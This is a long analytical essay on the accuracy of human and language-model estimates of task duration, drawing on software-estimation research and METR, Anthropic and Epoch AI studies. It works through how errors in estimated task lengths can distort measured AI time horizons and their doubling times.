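People often cite the high figure from the Standish Group, a consultancy, which is an average overrun of 89%. Moløkken and Jørgensen doubt this figure because Standish refused to tell them how it chose its projects, and because managers seem to have had to record projects that beat their plans as overruns of "less than 20%". *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, gives the overrun from the same 1994 report as 189%. A project that costs 189% of its estimate has an overrun of 89%, so the two figures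 may be the same result. The estimate ratio would be 0.53 for an 89% overrun and 0.35 for a 189% overrun.

Most of the other overruns are means, which make estimators look more optimistic than they typically were. In Heemstra's Dutch survey, 70% of projects went over budget, but only 28% did so by 10% or more. The median project therefore overran by less than 10%, a ratio above 0.91. In Bergeron's Canadian survey, 58% of projects overran by more than 20%, so the median ratio was below 0.83. Together with Jenkins's median of 0.75, these results suggest that a typical project's ratio is somewhere between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the organisation.

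These surveys are weak evidence for anything more precise. None used a random sample, and response rates, where researchers reported them, ranged from 23% to 51%. Managers may also have understated their own overruns. Still, InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* puts the average overrun at around 30% and finds little change since the 1980s.

Larger projects overran more in most of the surveys that looked at size, though Jenkins found overruns equally common in small, medium and large projects. In Heemstra's survey, 55% of projects that used more than 200 person-months of work overran by at least 10%, twice the share among all projects. Grouping projects by actual effort, as this comparison does, can make large projects look underestimated even when estimates are unbiased. The comparison also has little bearing on whether people underestimate a 20-hour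 task more than a two-hour one, because 200 person-months is more than 16 years of work for one person.

### Tasks of about two hours

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools also shows how well developers estimate small tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 real issues in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before starting an issue, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. In nearly all cases, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI.

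| | AI not allowed | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Issues completed | 110 | 136 |
| Average forecast for that condition | 106 min | 87 min |
| Average recorded time | about 101 min | about 135 min |
| Average forecast / average time | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Correlation of forecasts with times | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The recorded averages in the table are calculated from two published figures, an average of 2.0 hours for all issues and a 34% difference between the groups. Developers reported their own times, but screen recordings showed almost the same effect of AI.

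Without AI, the forecasts were about 5% too long on average, so they do not show the optimism common in estimates for whole projects. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in this average. The correlation of 0.59 means the forecasts explain only about a third of the variation in working times. METR had asked the developers to break up any issue that would take more than two hours, so the correlation would probably be higher for tasks that varied more in length.

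The forecasts may also have been less accurate than they look. Developers deliberately dropped 24 issues, 11 of them because they proved too hard. If those 11 had taken ten hours each, the average time would have been over 2.3 hours instead of 2.0, and the forecasts without AI would probably have looked too short. METR's baselines have the same problem because they exclude people who fail.

These developers had an easier job than someone estimating a benchmark task, because they knew the code, were predicting their own work and had chosen small tasks. The trial shows that professionals can be nearly unbiased under those conditions, but it doesn't show that they would be when estimating how long a stranger would take on a 20-hour task.

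### Misjudging the effect of AI

With AI, the average forecast was 87 minutes and the average recorded time was about 135. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but it lengthened the work by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This figure is lower than the raw difference of 34% because it adjusts for the forecasts made before the coin toss, which were slightly longer for the issues where AI was allowed.

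After completing the study, the developers still wrongly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

The developers had some idea of where AI would help. On the issues where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, AI did not slow them down. They were better at comparing issues than at judging how much time AI would save overall.

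Developers may misjudge how much AI speeds them up partly because they complete each issue only once, with AI or without it, and can't see how long it would have taken the other way. METR (2025) considered these poor estimates a more robust finding than the slowdown itself, which it suspected might not hold for other kinds of work or later models.

This could become a problem for benchmark estimates too. An annotator who now does everything with AI might estimate how long a task takes without it by taking their current time and adding what they think AI saves. If AI makes them 19% slower but they believe it saves 20%, their estimate will be about 1.5 times the correct time (1.19/0.80).

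### What changed in February 2026

The 19% slowdown is not a good guide to the effect of current AI tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first study, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

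METR believes the actual savings were larger, because the tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial can no longer measure by how much.

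The update does not repeat the comparison of forecasts with recorded times, so the evidence that developers overestimate AI's help still comes from the first study. For the returning developers, the estimated saving of 18% is close to the 24% that developers had forecast in early 2025. The same forecasts might therefore have been nearly right a year later, because the tools had improved.

One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Benchmarks already lack human timings for tasks that long, and these timings will be harder to get if professionals refuse to spend 20 hours working without AI. People who use AI may be unable to say how long one task took, because they often work on something else while an AI agent is running.

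### Estimating the same task twice

One person can give very different estimates on different days, even with the same information. Grimstad and Jørgensen measured this with seven experienced software consultants in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*. In each of three sessions about a month apart, the consultants estimated the hours they would need for 20 changes to a database system. The descriptions of the changes came from real user requests and ranged from a few lines to a page.

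Six of the changes appeared in two different sessions. Grimstad and Jørgensen placed them among dozens of others so that the consultants would not notice the repetition. This gave them 42 pairs of estimates, each pair made by one person for the same task.

When a consultant estimated the same task twice, the higher estimate was on average 71% above the lower one, and the median difference was 50%. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7. For one task, one consultant first estimated 80 hours and later 30, while another went from 6 hours to 16. All seven consultants had at least one task for which their higher estimate was at least double their lower one. Estimates were no more consistent for tasks of more than eight hours.

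If the true time were always halfway between the two estimates, the average error would still be about 20%. In the published pairs, one person's repeated estimates of the same task have a standard deviation of 0.42 on the log scale. METR found a standard deviation of 1.05 for the overall error in its estimates. If METR's estimators are as inconsistent as these consultants, inconsistency accounts for about a sixth of the variance in their errors. Asking the same expert again a month later and averaging the two answers would then reduce the standard deviation only from 1.05 to 1.01.

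The consultants also disagreed with each other. Their first estimates for the task in the example ranged from 6 to 80 hours. Across the six tasks, the standard deviation of single estimates, including each person's own inconsistency, was about 0.66 on the log scale. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in speed, since the consultants were estimating their own work. But Grimstad and Jørgensen also cite a study in which 14 project leaders estimated the same project. Their average estimate was 28 person-months with a standard deviation of 18, or about 0.6 on the log scale.

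### Anchoring

An irrelevant number can also shift an estimate towards itself, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) describes an experiment by Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg in which people had access to an early estimate based on very little information. They were told not to use it, but it strongly affected their own estimates. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite other research in which irrelevant information changed people's estimates even though they knew and accepted that it was irrelevant.

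Someone who sets the length of a benchmark task may first see several numbers that could influence their estimate, such as the task author's guess or the eight-hour limit for baseliners. A researcher who would have said 8 hours may settle on 14 after seeing a playtester's report of 18, even if they think 18 is far too high. The researcher shouldn't ignore the report, because hours that someone actually worked are relevant evidence. But they could write down their own estimate before seeing it and combine the two afterwards.

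METR could measure how seeing the author's guess affects estimates by showing it to a randomly chosen half of its estimators. This could be done without timing anyone on the tasks, so it would work for the longest tasks too.

### Combining estimates and splitting tasks

Grimstad and Jørgensen describe combining independent estimates as perhaps the best-established way to reduce inconsistency. Several software engineering studies support this approach. The gain depends on how much of the error is specific to each estimator.

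The disagreement among the consultants and project leaders allows a rough calculation for METR. Suppose that 0.6 of the noise on the log scale differs from one expert to the next. The noise that all experts share is then √(1.05² − 0.6²), or 0.86, and the average of n experts has a noise of

√(0.86² + 0.6²/n)

| Experts who estimate the task | Noise of their average | Equivalent number of timed attempts |
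|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Any number | at least 0.86 | at most 0.82 |

On these assumptions, no number of expert estimates would be as informative as one successful baseliner's time. Combining estimates would help more if METR's experts disagree with each other more than the people in these two studies did. METR could find out by asking several experts to estimate the same tasks.

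Splitting a task into parts can help in a similar way, because errors in the parts partly cancel. When Grimstad and Jørgensen added up each consultant's estimates for the six repeated tasks, the inconsistency fell from 50% to 36%. It would have fallen to about 20% if the tasks had been equally long and the errors independent, but a few long tasks made up most of the total, so less of the error cancelled.

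Errors from forgotten parts don't cancel, because they always make the total too short. Jørgensen therefore recommends making two separate estimates, one that adds up the parts and one that compares the whole task with similar ones. He also found support for using checklists. For a benchmark task, a checklist could include reading the instructions, setting up the software and finding out why a first solution fails the tests.

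### Records, feedback and formal models

Evidence is mixed on whether records of earlier tasks improve software estimates. In one of the studies Jørgensen reviewed, 25 students estimated 19 projects. The estimates were best when the students chose a similar past project and its recorded effort was then scaled by size. In another, of 140 changes to an industrial system, a model that looked up similar changes was more accurate than the original expert estimates. However, the comparison was unfair because the model could use records of later changes that the experts had not yet seen. In a third, student teams with access to a database of past projects estimated no better than teams without it.

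Even with records, someone has to choose a comparable task and adjust for the difference in size, which is hardest for METR's longest tasks. AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation* lists a recommendation to use the errors in past estimates to set minimum and maximum values for new ones. With METR's factor of four, an estimate of 20 hours would become a range of 5 to 80 hours.

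People learn little from experience alone about how wrong their estimates are. In a study of 54 software maintainers, a simple statistical model predicted unexpected problems better than the maintainers with long experience did. Jørgensen's review supports giving estimators feedback on their accuracy, but strong pressure to be accurate can make their estimates worse. In psychology experiments, strong motivation to be accurate made people's answers to difficult questions less accurate.

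Feedback could also correct differences between estimators. Grimstad and Jørgensen mention an earlier study in which people who had been more optimistic than others on past tasks were also more optimistic on later tasks in 68% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. If METR recorded who made each estimate, it could calculate each person's typical estimate ratio from the tasks that baseliners later completed, and use it to adjust that person's other estimates.

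The alternative to expert judgement is a formal model, which calculates effort from quantities such as the size of the software. Jørgensen reviewed 15 studies in 2004 and found five in favour of experts, five in favour of models and five with no difference. In *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort*, Jørgensen (2007) found that experts were more accurate on average than models in 10 of 16 studies.

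The experts did better than the model in all four experiments where nobody had adjusted it to the organisation's own data, while the model did at least as well as the experts in the four where someone had. But the estimators in those last four were mostly students, and the professionals had to work from project information in an unfamiliar format.

METR is well placed to fit a model to its own data, because it has measured times for about 160 tasks. The model could use the length of a known solution, the number of files involved and the type of work. For half-hour tasks, the model might well be more accurate than an expert. For 20-hour tasks, it would have to extrapolate from much shorter ones, and Jørgensen warns that models are likely to be less accurate for projects much larger than those they were fitted to.

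### Why project overruns are a poor correction for benchmark estimates

Companies and benchmark designers use estimates very differently. Even if software projects have a typical ratio of about 0.8, dividing every benchmark estimate by 0.8, so that 20 hours becomes 25, may not be justified.

In a company, the estimate can change the work. A team running late can leave out features, and a team with time to spare can polish its code beyond what the customer expects. Either response brings the actual hours closer to the estimate. Jørgensen cites a simulation study in which a focus on accuracy led people to act in ways that made an overoptimistic estimate more accurate. A benchmark solution either passes the tests or fails them, so the baseliner can't drop a requirement to save time. An estimation error that a company would hide by cutting scope therefore shows up in full.

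This also makes it hard to tell why some projects keep to their estimates better than others. *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns* (Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, 2005) found smaller effort overruns in projects that used flexible development methods, such as working in increments, than in projects that followed a fixed sequence of stages. Flexible methods may lead to better estimates, or they may make it easier for developers to change what they deliver.

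Commercial pressure, by contrast, makes estimates too low. A company that wants a contract may quote fewer hours than it expects to need, so an overrun on such a contract is not evidence that anyone misjudged the work. In the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 8% of Dutch organisations and 16% of those in New Zealand said they set estimates at the price they thought would win the job. Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect that many others do so without admitting or noticing it.

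Researchers can't easily remove these cases from the data, because the word "estimate" has several meanings. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found in *Software Effort Estimation Terminology* that textbooks and research papers often don't say whether an estimate means the most likely effort, the planned effort or the budget. A manager may set a tight plan to motivate the team or a generous budget to be safe, so the same project's overrun can differ depending on which figure a survey asked for.

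HCAST's contractors did not need a low estimate to win a contract, and the payment terms gave them a reason to report more hours. For some benchmark tasks, the ratio could therefore be above 1 rather than 0.8.

The results on inconsistency are easier to apply. The seven consultants had no customer to please and were not going to make the changes themselves, so they had no reason to bid low and could not adjust the work to fit their estimates. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 80 hours, which covers the lengths of most tasks METR has to estimate. But they were predicting their own time on a system they had worked on before, so people who estimate a stranger's time on an unfamiliar task may well be less consistent.

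## Language models as estimators of human task time

Some researchers now ask AI models how long a task would take a person, because they have far more tasks than anyone could time. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long the work in each of 100,000 Claude conversations would take a professional, and the average was 1.4 hours. Timing one person on each would cost over $8 million at about $60 an hour, which is roughly what METR seems to have paid for its baselines. A later Anthropic report applied the method to two million transcripts, according to The Decoder.

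Researchers who measure AI time horizons have fewer tasks but the same shortage of human timings. Each estimate from METR's experts was about as informative as half a timed attempt. If a language model's estimates were as good, benchmark designers could get one for every task at almost no cost.

### Anthropic's check against software tickets

Claude read each conversation and estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do what the AI had done. It was instructed to assume that this person had the right skills and tools and knew all the background, and to give a few sentences of reasoning before the number. A professional who knows all the background is more like METR's maintainers than its contractors, who took at least five times as long on the same issues.

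Anthropic first checked whether the wording of the prompt affected Claude's time estimates. It gave Claude 1,800 conversations with each of several prompts, which referred, for example, to an "employee with appropriate skills" or a "skilled professional". On a log scale, the estimates from different prompts had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Claude's estimates are therefore fairly stable across prompts, but they could still be inaccurate.

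Anthropic tested the accuracy of model estimates on 1,000 tasks from open-source projects that track their work in JIRA, a program for managing software tasks. Each task's ticket gives the developers' estimate and the time they later recorded. The rank correlation in this table compares only the order of the tasks, while the log correlation also depends on how far apart their times are. The last column is calculated from the rank correlation, assuming that times and estimates are lognormally distributed.

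| Estimator | Rank correlation with recorded time | Log correlation with recorded time | Chance of putting two random tickets in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 | 63% |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for ordering the tasks by duration, where neither did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The gap is wide on a log scale, where the developers' estimates explain 45% of the variation in recorded times and Claude's explain 21%. The developers probably did better mainly on very short and very long tickets, which affect a log correlation more than a rank correlation.

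Claude saw only a ticket's title and description, whereas the developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken. The developers may also have adjusted their work to fit their estimates, as software teams often can. The test also used a different prompt from the main study and required Claude to give a number without reasoning. The test is therefore weak evidence of how accurate Claude is when it can read a whole conversation and reason first.

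Claude's estimates were too high overall. They were also compressed, meaning too long for short tickets and too short for long ones, and this compression was much stronger than in the developers' estimates. Some compression is unavoidable when we sort tasks by their actual times and the estimates are noisy. If Claude's estimates varied as much as the recorded times, a correlation of 0.46 would mean that a ticket ten times as long as the typical one got an estimate only about 2.9 times as long (10^0.46). The developers' figure would be 4.7. If Claude's estimates varied less than the recorded times, the compression would be stronger.

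The study's main result is another reason to suspect that Claude's estimates of human time are too high. Claude estimated that AI shortened tasks by about 80%, but the randomized trials that Anthropic cites found savings of between 14% and 56%, except for one in which tasks took longer with AI. If the true saving were 40% and Claude were right about how long people spent with AI, its estimates of the time without AI would be three times too long. Anthropic offers other explanations for the gap, including work that people did outside the conversation and the older models used in some trials.

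### METR's coding-agent transcripts

METR (2026) tried the method in February, in an exploratory analysis by Amy Deng. The analysis covered 5,305 transcripts from seven METR employees who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. GPT-4o condensed the transcripts by summarizing the agent's actions and keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to get the same results without AI. Work the user had rejected or abandoned counted as zero.

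METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 estimates by staff. Four people estimated the times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the staff's on average, with some larger misses, and the log correlation was 0.83. METR notes that this is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test.

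But the developers' 0.67 is a correlation with recorded times, while GPT-5's 0.83 is with other estimates. Nobody had done these tasks without AI, so there were no recorded times to check GPT-5's estimates against. If an employee said two hours and GPT-5 said five, METR cannot tell which was closer.

GPT-5 gave longer times than the staff did in most of the 34 cases. METR suggests several reasons:

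- GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user simply left without complaining.
- It looked at each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone started again in a new session.
- Staff specialize in the kinds of work they do, so they are faster than a generic experienced engineer.

The third reason would not make GPT-5's estimate wrong for the person it was asked about. A horizon study needs the time a capable outsider would take, so the longer estimate might be better for that purpose.

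METR used GPT-5's time estimates to calculate that AI had made its staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks, and it treats this as an upper bound. Several employees also estimated their own speed-up, and each gave a lower figure than the one METR calculated for them. Even their estimates could be too high, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

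### Newer models against measured times

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compared time estimates from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with measured human times on Cybench, a set of security competition tasks. The models read each task's description, along with some example tasks for calibration, and estimated how many minutes an expert would need. They put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

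Liu and colleagues compared language models' estimates with those from BRIDGE, their own method, which estimates how long a task takes people from which AI models solve it, without using the task's text. BRIDGE's estimates were within a factor of two of the measured time for 92.3% of the tasks, with an R² of 0.45 (a correlation of about 0.67). Estimates from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were that close for markedly fewer tasks.

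But the models were estimating an expert's time, while Cybench's measured times are those of the first team to solve each task, so some of the apparent overestimate may not be an error. BRIDGE's close match with the fastest teams could likewise mean that its times are too short for a typical expert. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that no AI model solved, which probably include many of the longest.

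On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave compressed estimates that did not separate the longer time ranges well. However, the labels used for comparison are also human estimates. When METR checked six issues, contractors' times differed much less between easy and harder issues than the labels imply, so the models' compressed estimates could be closer to the contractors' times.

### Ranking tasks and getting the hours right

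All the correlations above ignore the overall scale of the estimates. Suppose that four tasks take people the times in the first column. One estimator doubles every time and another compresses the range:

| Actual time | Doubled | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 16 hours | 32 hours | 4 hours |

Both estimators rank the tasks perfectly, and both have a log correlation of exactly 1 with the actual times. Suppose the best AI models' horizon actually grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. With the doubled estimates, it appears to grow from 2 hours to 32, so every horizon is wrong but the doubling time is still four months. With the compressed estimates, it appears to grow from 1 hour to 4, a doubling time of eight months.

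We can write both kinds of error as

estimate = k × (actual time)^c

where k is the scale error and c is the compression. In the table, k is 2 for the first estimator and c is 1/2 for the second, with times in hours. The scale error drops out of the doubling time, while compression divides the doubling time by c. A horizon in hours therefore needs correct hours, and a doubling time needs correct *ratios* between short and long tasks. The right order is not enough for either.

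ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data fits this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even when a systematic error in the human times more than doubled the horizons. ErnestScribbler thinks only one untested bias, a form of compression, could change it. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones.

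Compression in a model's estimates may harm a horizon fit less than the table suggests. The fit sorts tasks by estimated length, so the important question is whether tasks estimated at four hours typically take four hours. Even if they do, the estimates can look compressed when the tasks are sorted by actual time, as Anthropic sorted them. Anthropic could check this by grouping its tickets by Claude's estimate and reporting the typical recorded time in each group.

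More recent models rank tasks by length in nearly the same order, but their estimates in hours differ considerably. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate the human time for 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The log correlation between any two models' estimates was 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

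This matters for Epoch AI's result, which depends on a threshold in hours. Epoch AI found that in the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the main contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work. If the three models estimate one day's output at 15, 24 and 37 hours, whether that day counts depends on which estimate is used. Epoch AI used the median of the three for each change. More reasoning would not have helped much. On a sample of 20 changes, it typically moved the estimate by about 10%, and giving the models the complete change and tools for reading files typically moved it no further.

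The high correlations do not show that the estimates are accurate, because models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. Epoch AI had no measured times to check against. It warns that METR's comparison with staff estimates does not apply to its own estimates, because Epoch AI's models saw code changes instead of transcripts.

Researchers need fairly few timings to correct a constant scale error. If a model's estimates scatter around single baseliners' times about as much as METR's experts' estimates probably did, researchers could time one person on each of 30 tasks and estimate the typical ratio of estimated to actual time to within a factor of about 1.6. They could then divide all the model's estimates by that ratio. To measure compression, they would need timings of both short and long tasks, and they lack timings of long tasks.

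### Do the estimates track what is hard for AI?

A language model's estimate of how long a task takes humans may be high because the task is hard for AI models. A time horizon calculated from such estimates would then partly measure AI performance against how hard tasks are for AI.

Suppose a task takes people five minutes, but every AI fails it because it requires reading a cluttered screen. With the correct estimate, these count as failures on a very short task and lower the AIs' time horizon. If the estimate is three hours, the same failures look normal and the horizon comes out longer. This error would also make the fitted curve look better, because success would fall more smoothly with estimated length.

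BRIDGE has this problem by design, since it infers human time from AI results. Liu and colleagues calibrate it on METR's tasks, where a straight line relating AI difficulty to the log of human time has an R² of 0.81. They then obtain a doubling time of about six months without using human times for the other benchmarks. Because METR's task lengths set the conversion from difficulty to hours, this result is only partly independent of METR's trend, although they present it as independent support. BRIDGE also cannot show that a benchmark is unusually hard for AI compared with people, because it would estimate longer human times for that benchmark's tasks instead.

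Errors on single tasks can also be large even with an R² of 0.81. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which suggests a log standard deviation of about 3. The unexplained 19% of the variance would then correspond to errors with a log standard deviation of 1.3, more than the 1.05 that METR (2026) found for its experts.

The relationship between AI difficulty and the log of human time is also not linear everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Anyone who inferred human time from AI results would have trouble telling tasks within that range apart.

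Models that estimate from a task description are not shown a table of AI results, so any circularity would be less direct. Some evidence suggests that they rely on what they have learned about human work. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models predicted how many seconds they would need for a task. GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically overestimated by a factor of four to six, with answers of up to several minutes for tasks that they finished in under ten seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that more recent models also tend to overestimate their own running times. If models give human-like durations even when asked about themselves, their estimates of human time probably aren't based on their own speed. Those estimates could still be affected by whether the model can identify a way to solve the task.

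A model that estimates human time from a full transcript also sees how much trouble the agent had. METR told GPT-5 to ignore failed attempts and the agent's own bugs, but found that some of the extra work was hard to separate, such as splitting a job into small steps that a person would skip, so a task that the agent struggled with could get too long a human time. Epoch AI's models saw the finished change and the messages attached to each step, which makes this error less likely.

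METR's timed tasks can be used to test for circularity. Task length increases 15-fold from two minutes to 30 minutes, and again from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours, but AI difficulty rises much more over the second step. If a model's time estimates rose by similar factors over both steps, they would contain information about human time that AI difficulty alone does not provide. If they barely rose over the first step, the model would probably be judging what is hard for AI. METR has published many of its task lengths, so researchers would have to use tasks whose lengths the model had not seen in training.

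Researchers could also have an old model and a new one estimate the same tasks. If the new model gave shorter times mainly for tasks that only it can solve, its ability would be affecting its estimates, much as Hinds's experts underestimated how long beginners would take. A study that used each new model as its estimator would then assign shorter times to the same tasks as AI improved, and would understate the growth in the horizon.

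## What errors in estimated durations do to time horizons

An error in one task's length hardly changes a horizon that METR fits to 228 tasks, but errors shared by many tasks can change it a lot. The effect of shared errors on the trend depends on how they vary with task length. If every estimate is off by the same factor, all the horizons shift but the doubling time stays the same. A bias that grows with task length changes the doubling time. Independent noise mainly distorts the horizons of models that pass nearly all of the tasks or almost none.

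Even if every estimate in METR's suite were biased by the same factor, the average error would be larger for long tasks, because more of their lengths are estimates rather than baselines. Estimates account for about 20% of the lengths below eight hours and 84% of those at or above it. If every estimate were double the true length and every baseline were correct, the geometric mean length would be 15% too high for the shorter group and 79% too high for the longer one.

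### How noise exaggerates growth

A task estimated at 20 hours probably takes less time than that, as in the shrinkage example. Models therefore pass more of the tasks estimated at 20 hours than they would of tasks that really take 20 hours, so a strong model's estimated horizon is too long. The estimate is too short for a weak model whose horizon is shorter than most of the tasks.

If the true lengths and the errors are both lognormal, a model with a true horizon h appears to have a horizon of

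m × (h/m)^(1/w)

where m is the median task length and w is the exponent from the shrinkage formula. With the earlier values (a median of one hour and w = 0.67), a true horizon of 7.5 hours looks like 20 hours, and one of 8 minutes looks like 3 minutes. Progress from the weaker model to the stronger is really 5.8 doublings but looks like 8.6, so the measured doubling time is a third too short, although the estimates have no bias at all.

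That example assumes that every length is an estimate and that few tasks are very short or very long. METR's lengths have a log standard deviation of about 3, so even if all of them were estimates, w would be 0.89 and the doubling time only 11% too short. Most of the lengths actually come from baselines, and Thomas Kwa reports in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that adding independent noise to the baselines barely changed the results. But the formula treats the suite as one smooth distribution. The real suite stops at 30 hours, and most of the lengths near that end are estimates, so the distortion could be much larger for the strongest models.

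### Bias that grows with task length

Suppose that horizons grow by N doublings according to the listed lengths. If the lengths near the top of that range are too long by b doublings, and those at the bottom are correct, the real growth is N − b doublings in the same period. The true doubling time is then the measured one multiplied by N/(N − b). A fourfold overestimate is two doublings, and a fourfold underestimate is minus two:

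| Measured growth | Doublings measured | Longest tasks overestimated fourfold | Longest tasks underestimated fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 11.3 doublings, doubling time 18% longer | 15.3 doublings, doubling time 13% shorter |
| From 1 hour to 16 hours | 4 | 2 doublings, doubling time twice as long | 6 doublings, doubling time a third shorter |

Kwa's defence of the long-run trend relies on the first row. Kwa argues that even errors correlated with task length would not affect the doubling time much, because METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham was worried about the second row. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR systematically over- or underestimates their lengths, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Both can be right, because the same error is a much larger share of one year's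 growth than of six years' growth.

Kwa estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published its paper in March 2025, doubling every 3.5 months compared with every six to seven months in the long run. For errors in estimated task lengths to explain the whole acceleration, the lengths that determine the later horizons would have to be about 2.3 times too long relative to those that determine the earlier ones. The true growth would then be 2.6-fold, a doubling every six and a half months.

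Individual METR estimates can easily be off by a factor of 2.3, but to explain the acceleration, the typical estimate would have to be off by that much. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at the end of those nine months, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and METR had baselines for most of its tasks shorter than eight hours. Errors in the estimates for tasks of about five hours could therefore hardly account for the acceleration on their own. Errors for longer tasks could contribute, because a model that passes several tasks listed at 16 hours gets a longer horizon even if its results on five-hour tasks stay the same.

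### When wrong lengths start to matter

How much an overestimated task raises a model's horizon depends on whether the model can solve it. In a hypothetical suite of ten tasks, six have correct lengths: two of 15 minutes, two of one hour and two of four hours. The other four also take four hours but have estimates of 16. If every model has a slope of β = 1, the best-fitting horizon makes the expected number of passes equal the actual number.

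| True horizon | Passes out of 10 | Fitted horizon | Fitted horizon without the four estimated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 8 hours | 7.7 | 19 hours | 8 hours |

The weaker model has a 6% chance of passing each of the four tasks, and would have a 1.5% chance if they really took the estimated 16 hours. It fails nearly all of them in either case, so the wrong lengths make little difference to its measured horizon. The stronger model passes two thirds of them but would pass only a third of tasks that really took 16 hours, so the wrong lengths more than double its measured horizon. As a result, the horizon appears to double six times between the two models when it really doubled five times.

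This probably explains why leaving out the estimated tasks made so little difference in 2025. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic reproduced METR's trend and then refitted it using only baselined tasks. With or without the estimated tasks, the trend reached month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 if the fit included only models since GPT-4o. abstractapplic suggested two possible reasons, that METR had removed the bias from its estimates and that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no AI had ever solved them. In a footnote, abstractapplic warned that errors in these tasks' estimates might not stay negligible for the next year's agents, and repeated the warning in 2026, when those agents had arrived.

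Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and nobody had measured the lengths of at least nine of them. According to Planned Obsolescence, the model solved four of the 14 reliably. A wrong length for one of these tasks changes how much credit Opus 4.6 gets for a success, whereas in 2025 it would mostly have changed how confidently the fitted curve predicted a failure.

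Repeating the removal test for these models would tell us little. Removing the tasks with estimated durations would leave only five of the current suite's 31 longest tasks, and a model as strong as Opus 4.6 would pass most of what remains. Its horizon would then depend on extrapolating the curve beyond nearly all the data. The eight-hour limit may also have made the measured times for the few remaining long tasks too short. The test would still be informative for models with horizons of an hour or two.

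### Capping lengths at eight hours

METR tried a less drastic test in its March 2026 methods note. It kept all the tasks but reduced every task length above eight hours to eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons.

Barry considers eight hours a conservative maximum, because several tasks probably take at least that long. Even with estimates capped at eight hours, some models kept a 50% horizon above eight hours. Barry concludes that gross overestimates of the longest tasks don't explain these long horizons. The horizons are extrapolations, since no task in the capped data is longer than eight hours, but the fitted curve still gives these models a better than even chance on tasks at the cap.

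A 15% reduction in a time horizon is about a quarter of a doubling. If the horizon grew sixfold between two models and the reduction applied only to the later one, the doubling time would rise by 10%, from 3.5 to 3.8 months. So overestimates above the cap explain little of the 2025 acceleration, unless many of the capped tasks really take much less than eight hours.

Barry acknowledges that the cap does not correct errors such as listing a two-hour task at six hours. About 40 of METR's estimates are for tasks shorter than eight hours, so such errors could matter too. The cap also cannot show what would happen if METR had underestimated the longest tasks.

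### Correcting for noise by simulation

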